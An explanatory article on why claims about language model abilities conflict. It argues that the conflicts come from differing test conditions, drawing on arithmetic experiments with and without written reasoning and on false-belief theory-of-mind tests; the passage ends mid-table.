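# Disputes over what language models can do, and the test conditions behind them

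## What does a claim that a language model can do something hold fixed?

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Since about 2020, researchers have argued over whether these programs can do tasks such as arithmetic, planning a sequence of actions, working out what a character in a story believes, and solving a puzzle that takes hundreds of moves. One group reports that models can do a task, and another replies that they cannot. Often the two groups tested the models in different ways. For example, one let the model write out its working and the other did not, or one attached a program that checked the answers. Whether the groups disagree then depends on what each of them held fixed.

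### How a language model answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker for the end of the answer or reaches a limit. The pick is usually partly random, to a degree controlled by a setting called the temperature, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next.

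The prompt is the text that the loop starts from: the question, any instructions, and perhaps a few solved examples. Each new token is fed back in as input, so what a model writes early in its answer can help with what it writes later. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. A model does a limited amount of computation per token, so it can do much less computation if it must answer at once than if it first writes a page of steps. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding correct outputs), to write a long chain of thought before answering.

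The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares how a system without reasoning and a reasoning system answered a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then defended it line by line, claiming that a white cube looks dark inside coffee. The reasoning system worked through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The example illustrates the difference between the two, but one riddle and two systems are too few to measure it.

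A tool is a program outside the model, such as a calculator, a search engine or an interpreter that runs code. The model writes a request in a set form, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory, repeated calls or feedback. On these grounds, the same report classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Saying that GPT-5 can do a task is therefore a different claim from saying that ChatGPT can.

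### The conditions that tests vary

Elicitation conditions ("conditions" for short) are everything other than the trained model that a tester holds fixed in a test. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) reviewed the designs of many published evaluations and sorted the choices evaluators make. The table draws on their framework and adds checkers and repeated attempts, which matter in several of the disputes.

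| Condition | What the tester decides |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording of the question and instructions, and any other text around them |
| Examples | How many solved cases come before the question, if any |
| Written reasoning | Whether the model may, must or must not write a chain of thought |
| Output limit | How many tokens the model may produce, usually including the chain of thought |
| Attempts | How many answers the model may give, and how the tester chooses among them |
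| Tools | Which outside programs the model may call |
| Checkers | Whether an external verifier (a program that checks whether an answer is correct) takes part, and whether its error report goes back to the model for another try, which is known as back-prompting |
| Answer format | A choice from a list, free text, a full list of moves or a program, and the rule for grading it |
| Settings and access | The temperature, and whether the tester used the bare model or a finished product |

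Some of these conditions, such as the output limit, look like minor details. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, three Qwen models (from the Chinese company Alibaba) gave a usable answer on 398 of 450 runs on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and on all 450 runs on ARC, a different question set. An accuracy figure counts the 52 missing answers as wrong, so nobody can tell from it whether a model got the mathematics wrong or never delivered a result. The paper limits this finding to these particular set-ups and does not conclude that mathematics itself caused the gap.

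Testing on more questions does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2025) treat the score on a question as the sum of the model's underlying score on that question, random error, and three shifts due to the phrasing, settings such as temperature, and the surrounding context. Averaging over more questions reduces the random error, but not necessarily the shifts. A benchmark typically has one phrasing per question, and if a tester uses a single prompt template for ten thousand questions, any bias in that template affects all of them.

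### Lewis and Kratzer on "can"

The word "can" caused confusion well before language models existed. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, the philosopher David Lewis (1976) imagined a man called Tim who travels back to 1920 and, the following year, lies in wait to shoot his own grandfather. Tim has a good rifle, a clear line of fire and plenty of practice, so he can do it, but he also cannot, because his grandfather died in bed in 1957. Lewis accepted both conclusions, which he wrote are "compatible because 'can' is equivocal".

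On Lewis's account, to say that something can happen is to say that it is possible together with certain facts, and context determines which facts, though not always very well. An ape can't speak Finnish because its larynx and nervous system rule that out. Lewis's own larynx and nervous system did not, so in that sense he could speak Finnish. But he had no training in the language, and if that fact is also held fixed, he couldn't. A speaker may use either set of facts, but it is a mistake to switch between them within one argument. Lewis added that replacing "can" with "is able to" or "has the capacity to" helps little, because the meaning of those expressions also depends on which facts are held fixed. The same presumably goes for "capability", the usual word in papers on language models.

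A year later the linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977), in *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, gave the idea a more general form. She argued that "must" and "can" are both relative to something in the background. Something must be so if it follows logically from that background, and can be so if it is compatible with it. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Ability and Possibility* (2020), repeats one of her later examples, "Hydrangeas can grow here". The sentence is true if hydrangeas grow here in some possible world with the same local climate and soil, whether or not anyone has planted one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) applies the idea to people. Jane can ride her bike given the facts about her body, but she can't if we also hold fixed that a thief has taken the bike.

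Garrett (2026) objects to this account in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, pointing out that speaking Finnish without ever having learnt it involves no logical contradiction. Lewis's example therefore fails if "possible together with" means only "free of contradiction". A defender could reply that the speaker also holds fixed the laws of nature and the facts about how people learn languages.

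Luck is a harder problem. Schwarz describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. In some possible world she happens to dial the right numbers, but we would not normally say that she can open the safe. Kratzer later added a ranking of possible worlds, so that only the best of them count. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this does not rule out a poor darts player's lucky bullseye, because the world in which it happens may be a perfectly good one. Romy Jaster's proposal, described in the current entry, addresses luck directly by requiring that a person with an ability succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. A tester can estimate that proportion for a language model by running the test many times.

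According to the encyclopedia, it also seems odd that what Jane is able to do should depend on the interests of whoever is talking about her. But this is a doubt about abilities themselves. Kratzer's account can still be right about sentences that contain "can", and the two sides of these disputes are asserting and denying such sentences.

### Model, task, conditions, success rate

A full claim about a language model has four parts: model M does task T under conditions C at success rate r.

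Let p be the share of attempts at T on which M succeeds under C. "M can do T" then means that p is at least r, the rate that the speaker requires. "M cannot do T" means that p is below the rate that the speaker requires. For one model, one task and one set of conditions there is a single p, so two speakers who require the same rate cannot both be right. If one requires 50% and the other 95%, and p is 80%, both are right. And if the conditions differ there are two values of p, one of which may be high and the other low. "M can" and "M cannot" therefore contradict each other only when C and the required r match. (M and T have to match too. People use one name for several versions of a model, and "planning" covers many different problems.)

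Researchers set r at very different levels, often without stating it. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's reach if the chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls a task feasible only if the chance of success exceeds a margin large enough to rule out lucky guesses. A model that solves a problem once in 200 tries counts as able to solve it at a threshold of 1 in 1,000, but not at any threshold above 1 in 200.

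The number of attempts greatly affects the success rate. If a model solves a question with probability p in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, a batch of 50 attempts contains a correct answer about 92% of the time. Someone still has to find that answer, so a tester who reports 92% as what the model can deliver has usually also assumed a way to identify it.

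Many claims leave out the conditions, C. "M can do T" then tends to mean that M succeeds under some conditions. "M cannot do T" may mean that M fails under all reasonable conditions, or only that it failed under the conditions tested. One reliable success refutes the claim that M fails under all reasonable conditions, provided that both sides accept the conditions as reasonable, but one failure does not refute the claim that M succeeds under some. Much of the disagreement in these disputes comes from treating a failure under one set of conditions as a failure under all of them.

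### Three diagnoses

When one side claims that a model can do something and the other that it cannot, there are three possible diagnoses:

- Compatible claims: both can be true once each side states its conditions.
- Conflicting results: the sides have different findings for the same model and task under the same conditions, and only better evidence can settle the matter.
- A dispute over what counts: the sides accept all the results and still disagree about which conditions leave the ability the model's own.

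A reader can tell them apart by stating C (and r) for both sides, asking whether both claims can be true, and then asking what each side still denies. In an invented example, Ruth and Ivo test the same model on alphabetizing 40 surnames. Each test uses 100 lists and requires a 90% success rate. Ruth claims that the model can do the task, and Ivo claims that it can't.

| Test | Conditions | Lists in correct order |
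|---|---|---|
| Ruth's first test | Chain of thought, 4,000 tokens, no tools | 94 of 100 |
| Ivo's first test | Sorted list only, no chain of thought, no tools | 12 of 100 |
| Ivo's repeat of Ruth's test | Chain of thought, 4,000 tokens, no tools | 51 of 100 |
| Ruth's test with a tool | The model may write and run a short program | 100 of 100 |

Suppose first that Ruth and Ivo have each run only the opening test. Ruth's full claim is that the model sorts the names when it can write out its working. Ivo's is that the model doesn't sort them when it has to give the list immediately. These claims are compatible, so Ruth and Ivo could each accept both.

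Now Ivo repeats Ruth's test and gets 51 where she got 94. With 100 lists each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 to 15 points, and this one is 43, so the results conflict for now. Ruth and Ivo should look for a difference that neither of them wrote down. Perhaps Ivo's lists had more names beginning with "Mac" and "Mc" and his grading rule was stricter, or the company updated the model between the two tests. If they find such a difference and it explains the gap, the claims are compatible. Otherwise they need more runs.

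In the test with a tool, Ivo and Ruth both accept the score of 100 but disagree about what counts as the model's own ability. Ivo objects that a sorting routine put the names in order and the model only called it. Ruth answers that any sensible clerk with a computer would do the same, and that knowing which program to write is the skill. Running the test again would not change either one's mind. A related, older argument concerns competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does in a given test). *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that a demanding task can hide competence and that a high score need not prove it.

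Two people may still disagree after their claims turn out to be compatible. Ivo may grant that the model sorts the names with a chain of thought and that his own test did not allow one, but still maintain that only sorting without it shows any grasp of the alphabet. His and Ruth's claims about the scores are then compatible, but they disagree about whether written working is part of the ability.

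## Can language models do arithmetic without writing out the steps?

To multiply 47 by 86 on paper, a person might work out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 80 = 3,760, then add the two to get 4,042. A language model that writes out its working can do the same, because it can read back the 282 and the 3,760. A model that is allowed to write only the answer has to get to 4,042 without those intermediate results in the text.

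Since 2021, some researchers have reported that language models can do arithmetic, and others that they cannot. Whether the model was allowed to write out the steps explains much of the difference in results. How researchers trained the models and how long the numbers were explain the rest.

### What a model has to work out before it answers

A formula in Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, gives each digit of a product separately. For each column of the answer, multiply the pairs of digits that belong to that column, add up the results, and add the carry from the column to the right. The last digit of this total goes into the answer and the rest is the next carry. For 47 × 86, this gives:

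| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Column total | Digit of the answer | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The method produces the digits from right to left, but a model normally writes numbers from left to right. It therefore has to start with the 4 in the thousands column, which comes last in the table. Without the carry of 8 from the tens column, the first digit would be 3, because 4 × 8 = 32. The carry raises 32 to 40. So before the model writes anything, it needs the digit products and the carries, or other information that determines the first digit. Instead of following the school method, it could, for example, estimate the size of the product to get the first digit and use only 7 × 6 to get the last.

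A model may also have memorized the answer. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and many of their products probably appear in the text that models learn from. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so memorization helps much less, and tests with longer numbers give better evidence of whether a model can calculate. Multiplying two four-digit numbers also takes 16 single-digit multiplications, compared with 4 for two-digit numbers.

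### Early tests with and without written steps

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) gave language models a "scratchpad", which is room to write intermediate steps. They further trained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits. Some models were trained to write only the sum, and others to write out the school method first. For 29 + 57, the second group would write that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carry 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. Models above a certain size learned to add with a scratchpad, but even the largest did not learn without one. When adding numbers with nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one did better the larger they were.

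The same team compared the two conditions on evaluating polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, and on predicting the output of short computer-generated programs. In the table, "few-shot" means the model had only a few solved examples in the prompt, and "fine-tuned" means it was trained further on the task.

| Task | Training | Answer only | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Few-shot | 8.8% | 20.1% |
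| Polynomials | Fine-tuned | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Short programs | Few-shot | 11% | 26.5% |
| Short programs | Fine-tuned | 20% | 41.5% |

The 26.5% score depends on a change in the grading rule. The original rule required the model to name the final value "output", but the model kept naming it "v0" and scored roughly zero. Nye and colleagues then graded the value of v0 instead. A scratchpad also did not always help. On programs written by people, with only 374 tasks to train on, the model got 5% right with a scratchpad and 10% without one.

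Their explanation was that a direct answer has to come from a single forward pass, which is one run through the model's fixed number of layers. They concluded that researchers could get existing models to do multi-step calculations by changing the task rather than the model's design.

Training on worked steps turned out to be unnecessary for large models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few questions with worked solutions in the prompt and let the model imitate them, a method they named chain-of-thought prompting. With eight such examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM got the best score at that time on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had been trained on the task and was helped by a verifier. Wei and colleagues concluded that reasoning abilities emerge naturally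 in sufficiently large models.

A year later, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported a much less optimistic result in *Faith and Fate*. Asked to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers with no solved examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Fine-tuning on written steps gave the same pattern, as did training for much longer, which cost up to $50,000 per run.

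Dziri and colleagues also checked how often parts of each calculation appeared in the training data. These parts appeared much more often for problems the model got right than for problems it got wrong. They concluded that the models mostly match fragments of calculations they have seen, rather than learning a general procedure, and that transformers (the design behind nearly all large language models) may be inherently limited on tasks with many dependent steps. They supported this with an argument that errors compound over long sequences.

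In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) report GPT-4's accuracy by number of digits. They simply asked it for the answer, 100 times for each combination of operation and length.

| Digits in each number | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| 2 | 100% | 82% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 43% | 29% |
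| 4 | 99% | 13% | 6% |
| 5 | 100% | 5% | 0% |

These figures are for GPT-4, which is now an old model. Even for GPT-4, a general statement about "arithmetic" would have meant little, because the model added five-digit numbers perfectly but almost never multiplied them correctly. The prompt neither asked for steps nor ruled them out, so GPT-4 may have written them in some replies. The 43% here for three-digit multiplication is well below the 59% in *Faith and Fate*. Chance may explain part of that gap, and the two teams used different prompts and possibly different versions of GPT-4.

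### What the theorems rule out

Some researchers have tried to settle the question mathematically, by proving what a transformer of a given size could do with the best possible parameters. They treat the model as a circuit and study how the circuit has to grow as the input gets longer. The class TC0 contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length and each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that has to answer without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0.

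Guhao Feng and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under a common assumption, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in that length. They assumed that the complexity class TC0 is smaller than the class NC1, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. The theorem covers expressions such as 3 + (2 − 1) × 5, in which the numbers wrap around at a fixed prime, like the hours on a clock. With a chain of thought, a transformer of constant size can evaluate these expressions by rewriting them one step at a time, here as 3 + 1 × 5, then 3 + 5, then 8.

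The theorem only covers what happens as expressions get longer without limit. In *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025) prove that for any maximum length, there is a transformer that has memorized the answer to every expression up to that length and needs no chain of thought. Memorization isn't a practical way to do arithmetic, because the number of expressions grows exponentially with their length. But their result does mean that we can't use the theorem to determine whether an existing model can evaluate expressions with, say, ten operations.

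The theorem also doesn't cover 47 × 86. Multiplying two whole numbers of any length is in TC0, so a fixed number of layers is not in itself an obstacle. Amiri, Huang and colleagues note in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) that transformers can in principle express multiplication with unlimited precision but not with fixed precision.

Amiri and colleagues prove a limit on multiplication, but for a simplified kind of transformer. In a real transformer, each attention head (a component that brings in information from other tokens) can draw on many tokens at once, but in their hard-attention model each head reads from exactly one. They show that if such a model writes too short a chain of thought, fixing some of the input digits can settle the answer while a large share of the digits remain free to vary. That can't be done for some problems,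 such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, where changing any single digit changes the answer. They use the same method to show that computing the middle digit of a product of two N-digit binary numbers takes a number of written steps that grows at least in proportion to N. They also found a procedure for the whole product that needs only slightly more, about N log N steps, while the school method needs about N².

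This limit applies to the hardest inputs, and Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could manage with far fewer steps. The limit also describes how the number of steps grows with input length, so it doesn't show that a large model needs to write anything down to multiply four-digit numbers.

### Why small models do not learn to multiply

A model can fail at multiplication because no setting of its parameters can represent the procedure, or because such a setting exists but training doesn't find it. A low score doesn't show which is the cause.

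Bai and colleagues tested whether small transformers fail at four-digit multiplication because of their size or their training. They trained a two-layer model from scratch on 80,800 examples. When the examples contained only questions and answers, the model got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. A 12-layer model did no better. They then trained another two-layer model on examples that at first included all the written steps, and removed eight more tokens of those steps in each round of training until only the question and answer remained. This model got 100% of new problems right while writing only the answer. Two layers are therefore enough to represent four-digit multiplication, and the first model failed because ordinary training did not teach it how.

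In the ordinary training run, the model quickly learned the first digit of the answer and the last two, and later one more, but it never learned the four in the middle. The middle digits depend on the most information. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of digits, while the last digit depends on one. The successful model's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at various positions in the text, and its second layer collected the results needed for each digit of the answer.

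Bai and colleagues trained another two-layer model to write only the answer, but added a second target. While producing each digit, the model also had to predict that column's total, including any carry, which for 47 × 86 would be 42, 84, 40 and 4. Accuracy rose from about 1% to 99%. The model was never trained on a written chain of steps, but the second target specified which intermediate results to compute, which is much more guidance than questions and answers provide.

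Amiri and colleagues give a more general reason why the middle digits are hard. They call a function sensitive if changing a single input digit often changes the output, and the middle digits of a product are especially sensitive. Two of them had earlier found that transformers can represent highly sensitive functions only with very finely tuned parameters, which ordinary training tends to miss when inputs are long. Written steps help because each depends on only a few earlier tokens. When the team trained small transformers on binary numbers with up to 16 digits, the models that answered directly did worst on the middle digits, while those that wrote out the N log N procedure succeeded at every length.

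None of these experiments shows that ordinary training on answers can never work. Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning, which they describe as a plateau, though many people would call it a success. The networks in these experiments were also trained only on multiplication problems, so their failures are weak evidence of what a commercial model can do after training on a large part of the internet.

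### Digit order and layout

Writing the answer backwards makes the task easier in one respect. If a model writes the answer to 47 × 86 as 2404 instead of 4042, it starts with the 2, which needs only 7 × 6, and each later digit needs the carry from the digit just written. The formats Qiu and colleagues tested on small transformers include this reversed order and one in which the model first writes the product of one number and each digit of the other.

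But reversing the digits is not enough, since the two-layer model that got about 1% right already wrote its numbers backwards. A likely reason is that the digits of the answer don't record the carries. After the model writes the 2 in 2404, its output contains the 2 but not the column total, which could have been 12 or 42. It has to work out the carry of 4 again from the original digits, which in the middle of a long product requires recomputing many digit products. A written chain of thought can include the column totals.

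Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that much of the difficulty comes from writing the problem as a single line of text, where digits that have to be combined may be far apart. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells. Trained on numbers with 2 to 6 binary digits, a network with 321 parameters learned the rule for updating a cell and its neighbors. It then applied the rule repeatedly to multiply numbers with up to 4,096 binary digits, and made no errors in the tests.

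Small transformers on the same grid learned to predict a single update perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they applied it repeatedly to larger grids, so a suitable layout was not enough for them either. The 321-parameter network also had considerable help. Its grid started with the digit products filled in, and it was trained on the correct next state at each step. It took 4,106 updates to multiply the longest numbers, and each updated grid is an intermediate result that the network takes as input, much as a language model does with its chain of thought. The experiment is good evidence that multiplication consists of simple local steps, but it doesn't show that a network can skip them.

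Training methods strongly affect how well models do arithmetic on numbers of a fixed length. According to Wei, another team raised the accuracy of transformers on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining techniques such as reversing the digits, adding layers, training on short numbers before long ones, and balancing the examples better. The improvement did not carry over to longer numbers.

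### Large models that have to answer at once

Commercial models can now do a fair amount of mathematics without writing out the steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, took a test of 907 mostly easy competition problems, most of them from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. The prompt contained ten solved problems, and the model's reply was prefilled with "Answer:" so that it had to give the result immediately. It got 45% right. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it got 90.6% right, and some of the remaining errors were probably mistakes in the answer key.

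The choice of problems matters because a model may have memorized the answers. On several better-known sets of competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% without writing any working, and it did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A model that was calculating the answers would probably do worse on the hard ones. Opus 4.5 did do worse on the harder problems in the set of 907, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of its 45% score there.

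Opus 4.5 also did better when the prompt included extra text with no working in it. Its score rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were placed between the problem and the answer, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Repeating the problem five times or adding 300 words of dummy Latin had the same effect. The extra tokens probably give the model more places to compute and store intermediate results in parallel. They don't add layers, so they can't replace a chain of steps in which each depends on the last. The model might instead take the extra text as a hint that a correct answer matters, but this is less likely because changing how the prompt described the text made almost no difference.

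Amiri and colleagues also prove that meaningless filler is almost useless for deciding whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s, because the amount needed grows faster than any polynomial in the string's length. Despite the apparent conflict, a gain of six percentage points on short contest problems is compatible with this result, because the proof concerns hard-attention transformers and strings of unlimited length.

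The contest problems involve a lot of arithmetic but also some algebra and reasoning, so the 45% score doesn't measure multiplication specifically. The result is also a year old, and newer models may well do better. Bai and colleagues point out that some commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may be using a tool. Whether a calculator counts as part of the model's ability is a separate question.

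### Were the two sides contradicting each other?

The claims in this dispute are mostly compatible. "GPT-4 can't multiply five-digit numbers" was true when people asked it for only the answer and expected it to be right more than 5% of the time. "Language models can do multi-step arithmetic" was true of models that wrote out the steps, on problems of moderate size. Results from small models support both claims. Among models that had the same number of layers and wrote only the answer, accuracy on four-digit multiplication ranged from about 1% to 100%, depending on how the model learned.

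The two sides also required different success rates. Dziri and colleagues were looking for full mastery, meaning 100% accuracy on problems both within and beyond the sizes in training. Nye and colleagues counted it as progress when a scratchpad raised accuracy on polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%, a large improvement that is still far from mastery.

The results on longer problems look closer to a conflict. Scratchpads helped models add numbers longer than any in training, but didn't help GPT-3 with larger multiplications. The tasks were different, though, because making the numbers in a sum one or two digits longer adds one or two steps of the same kind, while a longer multiplication has many more steps and more results to track.

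*Faith and Fate* claimed more than its results showed when it described the trouble with sequential answers as a fundamental challenge that step-by-step solutions cannot resolve. That claim covers every way of writing the steps, but the paper tested only a few models and a few formats. Dziri and colleagues acknowledged that other formats might give different results, and that they lacked the budget to train on more data. The later experiments showed that other formats do give different results, at least for small models and numbers of limited length.

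There is also a dispute over what counts as success. When Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size that was not in the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error. They took this as a sign of memorization. Those answers would still count as successes for someone who only needs the product, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model has learned to multiply.

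## Do failures on reworded stories show that models lack theory of mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people and to use them to explain and predict what they do. Psychologists often test for it with a story in which a character believes something false. To predict what the character will do, a child has to set aside her own knowledge.

In the early 1980s the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi. Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is out she moves it to a green one. When Maxi comes home he will look in the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know she moved it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- and four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57%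 of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Psychologists call this kind of false-belief test "unexpected transfer". In the other common kind, "unexpected contents", a container holds something other than what its label or appearance suggests.

Since 2023, researchers have given both kinds of story to language models. Models often got the standard stories right and then failed when someone changed a detail. Some researchers concluded that models have a theory of mind, and others that they don't.

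### The popcorn bag and its transparent version

The psychologist Michal Kosinski used the first story below in a 2023 preprint, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Soon afterwards, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed it into the second.

| | Original | Transparent version |
|---|---|---|
| Story | A bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it. She can't see what is inside. She reads the label. | The bag of popcorn has the same misleading label but is made of transparent plastic. Sam, who has never seen it before, finds it and reads the label. |
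| What Sam believes is in the bag | Chocolate, because the label is her only evidence | Popcorn, because she can see it |

Kosinski gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the original story followed by an unfinished sentence and recorded the probabilities of possible next words, so the model had to answer without a chain of thought. For a sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, "popcorn" had a probability of 100%. For one about what she believes is in the bag, "chocolate" had 99%. A third sentence said that Sam is delighted to have found the bag and stopped before naming what she loves eating; "chocolate" had 82%.

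In Kosinski's unexpected-transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves, and John comes back. GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability to John thinking the cat is in the basket, and the same to his looking for it there. He compared the model's overall performance to that of nine-year-old children.

The final version of the study came out in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. It covered 11 models, and the best, GPT-4, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*). A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks for the study, so that models could not simply repeat answers from their training data (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*).

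Ullman used the same method with the most recent version of GPT-3.5 and made eight changes to the two stories. The table gives the probability of the answer that would have been right for the original story. The "belief" column covers sentences about what the character believes or thinks, and the "behavior" column covers sentences about what Sam loves eating or where a character will look for the cat.

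| Change to the story | Belief | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend, whom Sam believes, has told her that the bag contains popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | 97% | 74% |
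| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

In 15 of the 16 cases, GPT-3.5 gave a higher probability to the answer that fit the original story. The exception was the question of what Sam loves eating when the bag is transparent, where it gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman at first reported a failure there too, but later traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which had made "chocolate" the more likely word.

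### How much should one failure count?

Ullman argues that failures should outweigh average success in tests of theory of mind, though he expected some readers to dismiss these failures as outliers among many successes. He gives the example of a machine that correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is over 99%, yet it doesn't seem to have learned a general method of multiplying.

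This is a good argument against the claim that a model has a fully general method, but it doesn't show why the model failed. A person who knows long multiplication may well get 213 × 261 wrong without paper, and many language models multiply much better when they can write out the steps. GPT-3.5 had to complete each sentence immediately. It may have lacked a method for working out beliefs, or it may have had one but needed to write out the steps to apply it.

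On the reworded stories, GPT-3.5 nearly always preferred the answer to the original story, often by a wide margin. If the changes had merely confused it, its preferences would probably have been divided between the two answers. It apparently relied on what the two versions have in common, such as the misleading label, and gave too little weight to the detail that changes the answer.

Some of the altered stories are also less clear than the phrase "trivial alterations" suggests. If Sam can't read, she has no reason to expect either popcorn or chocolate, so neither word is a good answer. In the last story, John and Mark both come back, and the text says they don't know what happened in the room while they were away. Mark moved the cat before he left, so he should still expect to find it in the box, but the sentence hints that he has missed something. The story with transparent containers and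 the one with the cat on top of the containers include a similar sentence about John.

Ullman's argument also assumes that anyone with a theory of mind would pass. James Strachan and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that compared models with people on a range of tests. They gave people altered stories like Ullman's, and people did worse on them than on the originals. According to Hu and colleagues, the models still did significantly worse than the people. On the study's standard tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, GPT-4 did as well as people or better, but Keller and Eisenmann object that those tests came from earlier publications and were probably in its training data.

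An occasional failure on these stories therefore doesn't show that someone lacks a theory of mind, though the gap between people and models still needs explaining. Ullman himself co-wrote the 2025 re-evaluation, which recommends measuring how people do on the same items instead of assuming they will get nearly everything right.

### Why the transparent container caused trouble

Ullman tried each change on a single story. Natalie Shapira and colleagues then tested the changes systematically, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% of the transparent-container items right. GPT-4 had solved 90% of Kosinski's unexpected-contents tasks. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) reports both figures and investigates which step the models were missing.

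SCALPEL is a method that makes small changes to a story to test one possible explanation for a model's failure at a time. In one of the 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Each model answered each version of each story 20 times, with each answer limited to 30 tokens. Guessing between the two options would be correct 50% of the time.

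| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
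| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognizes what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

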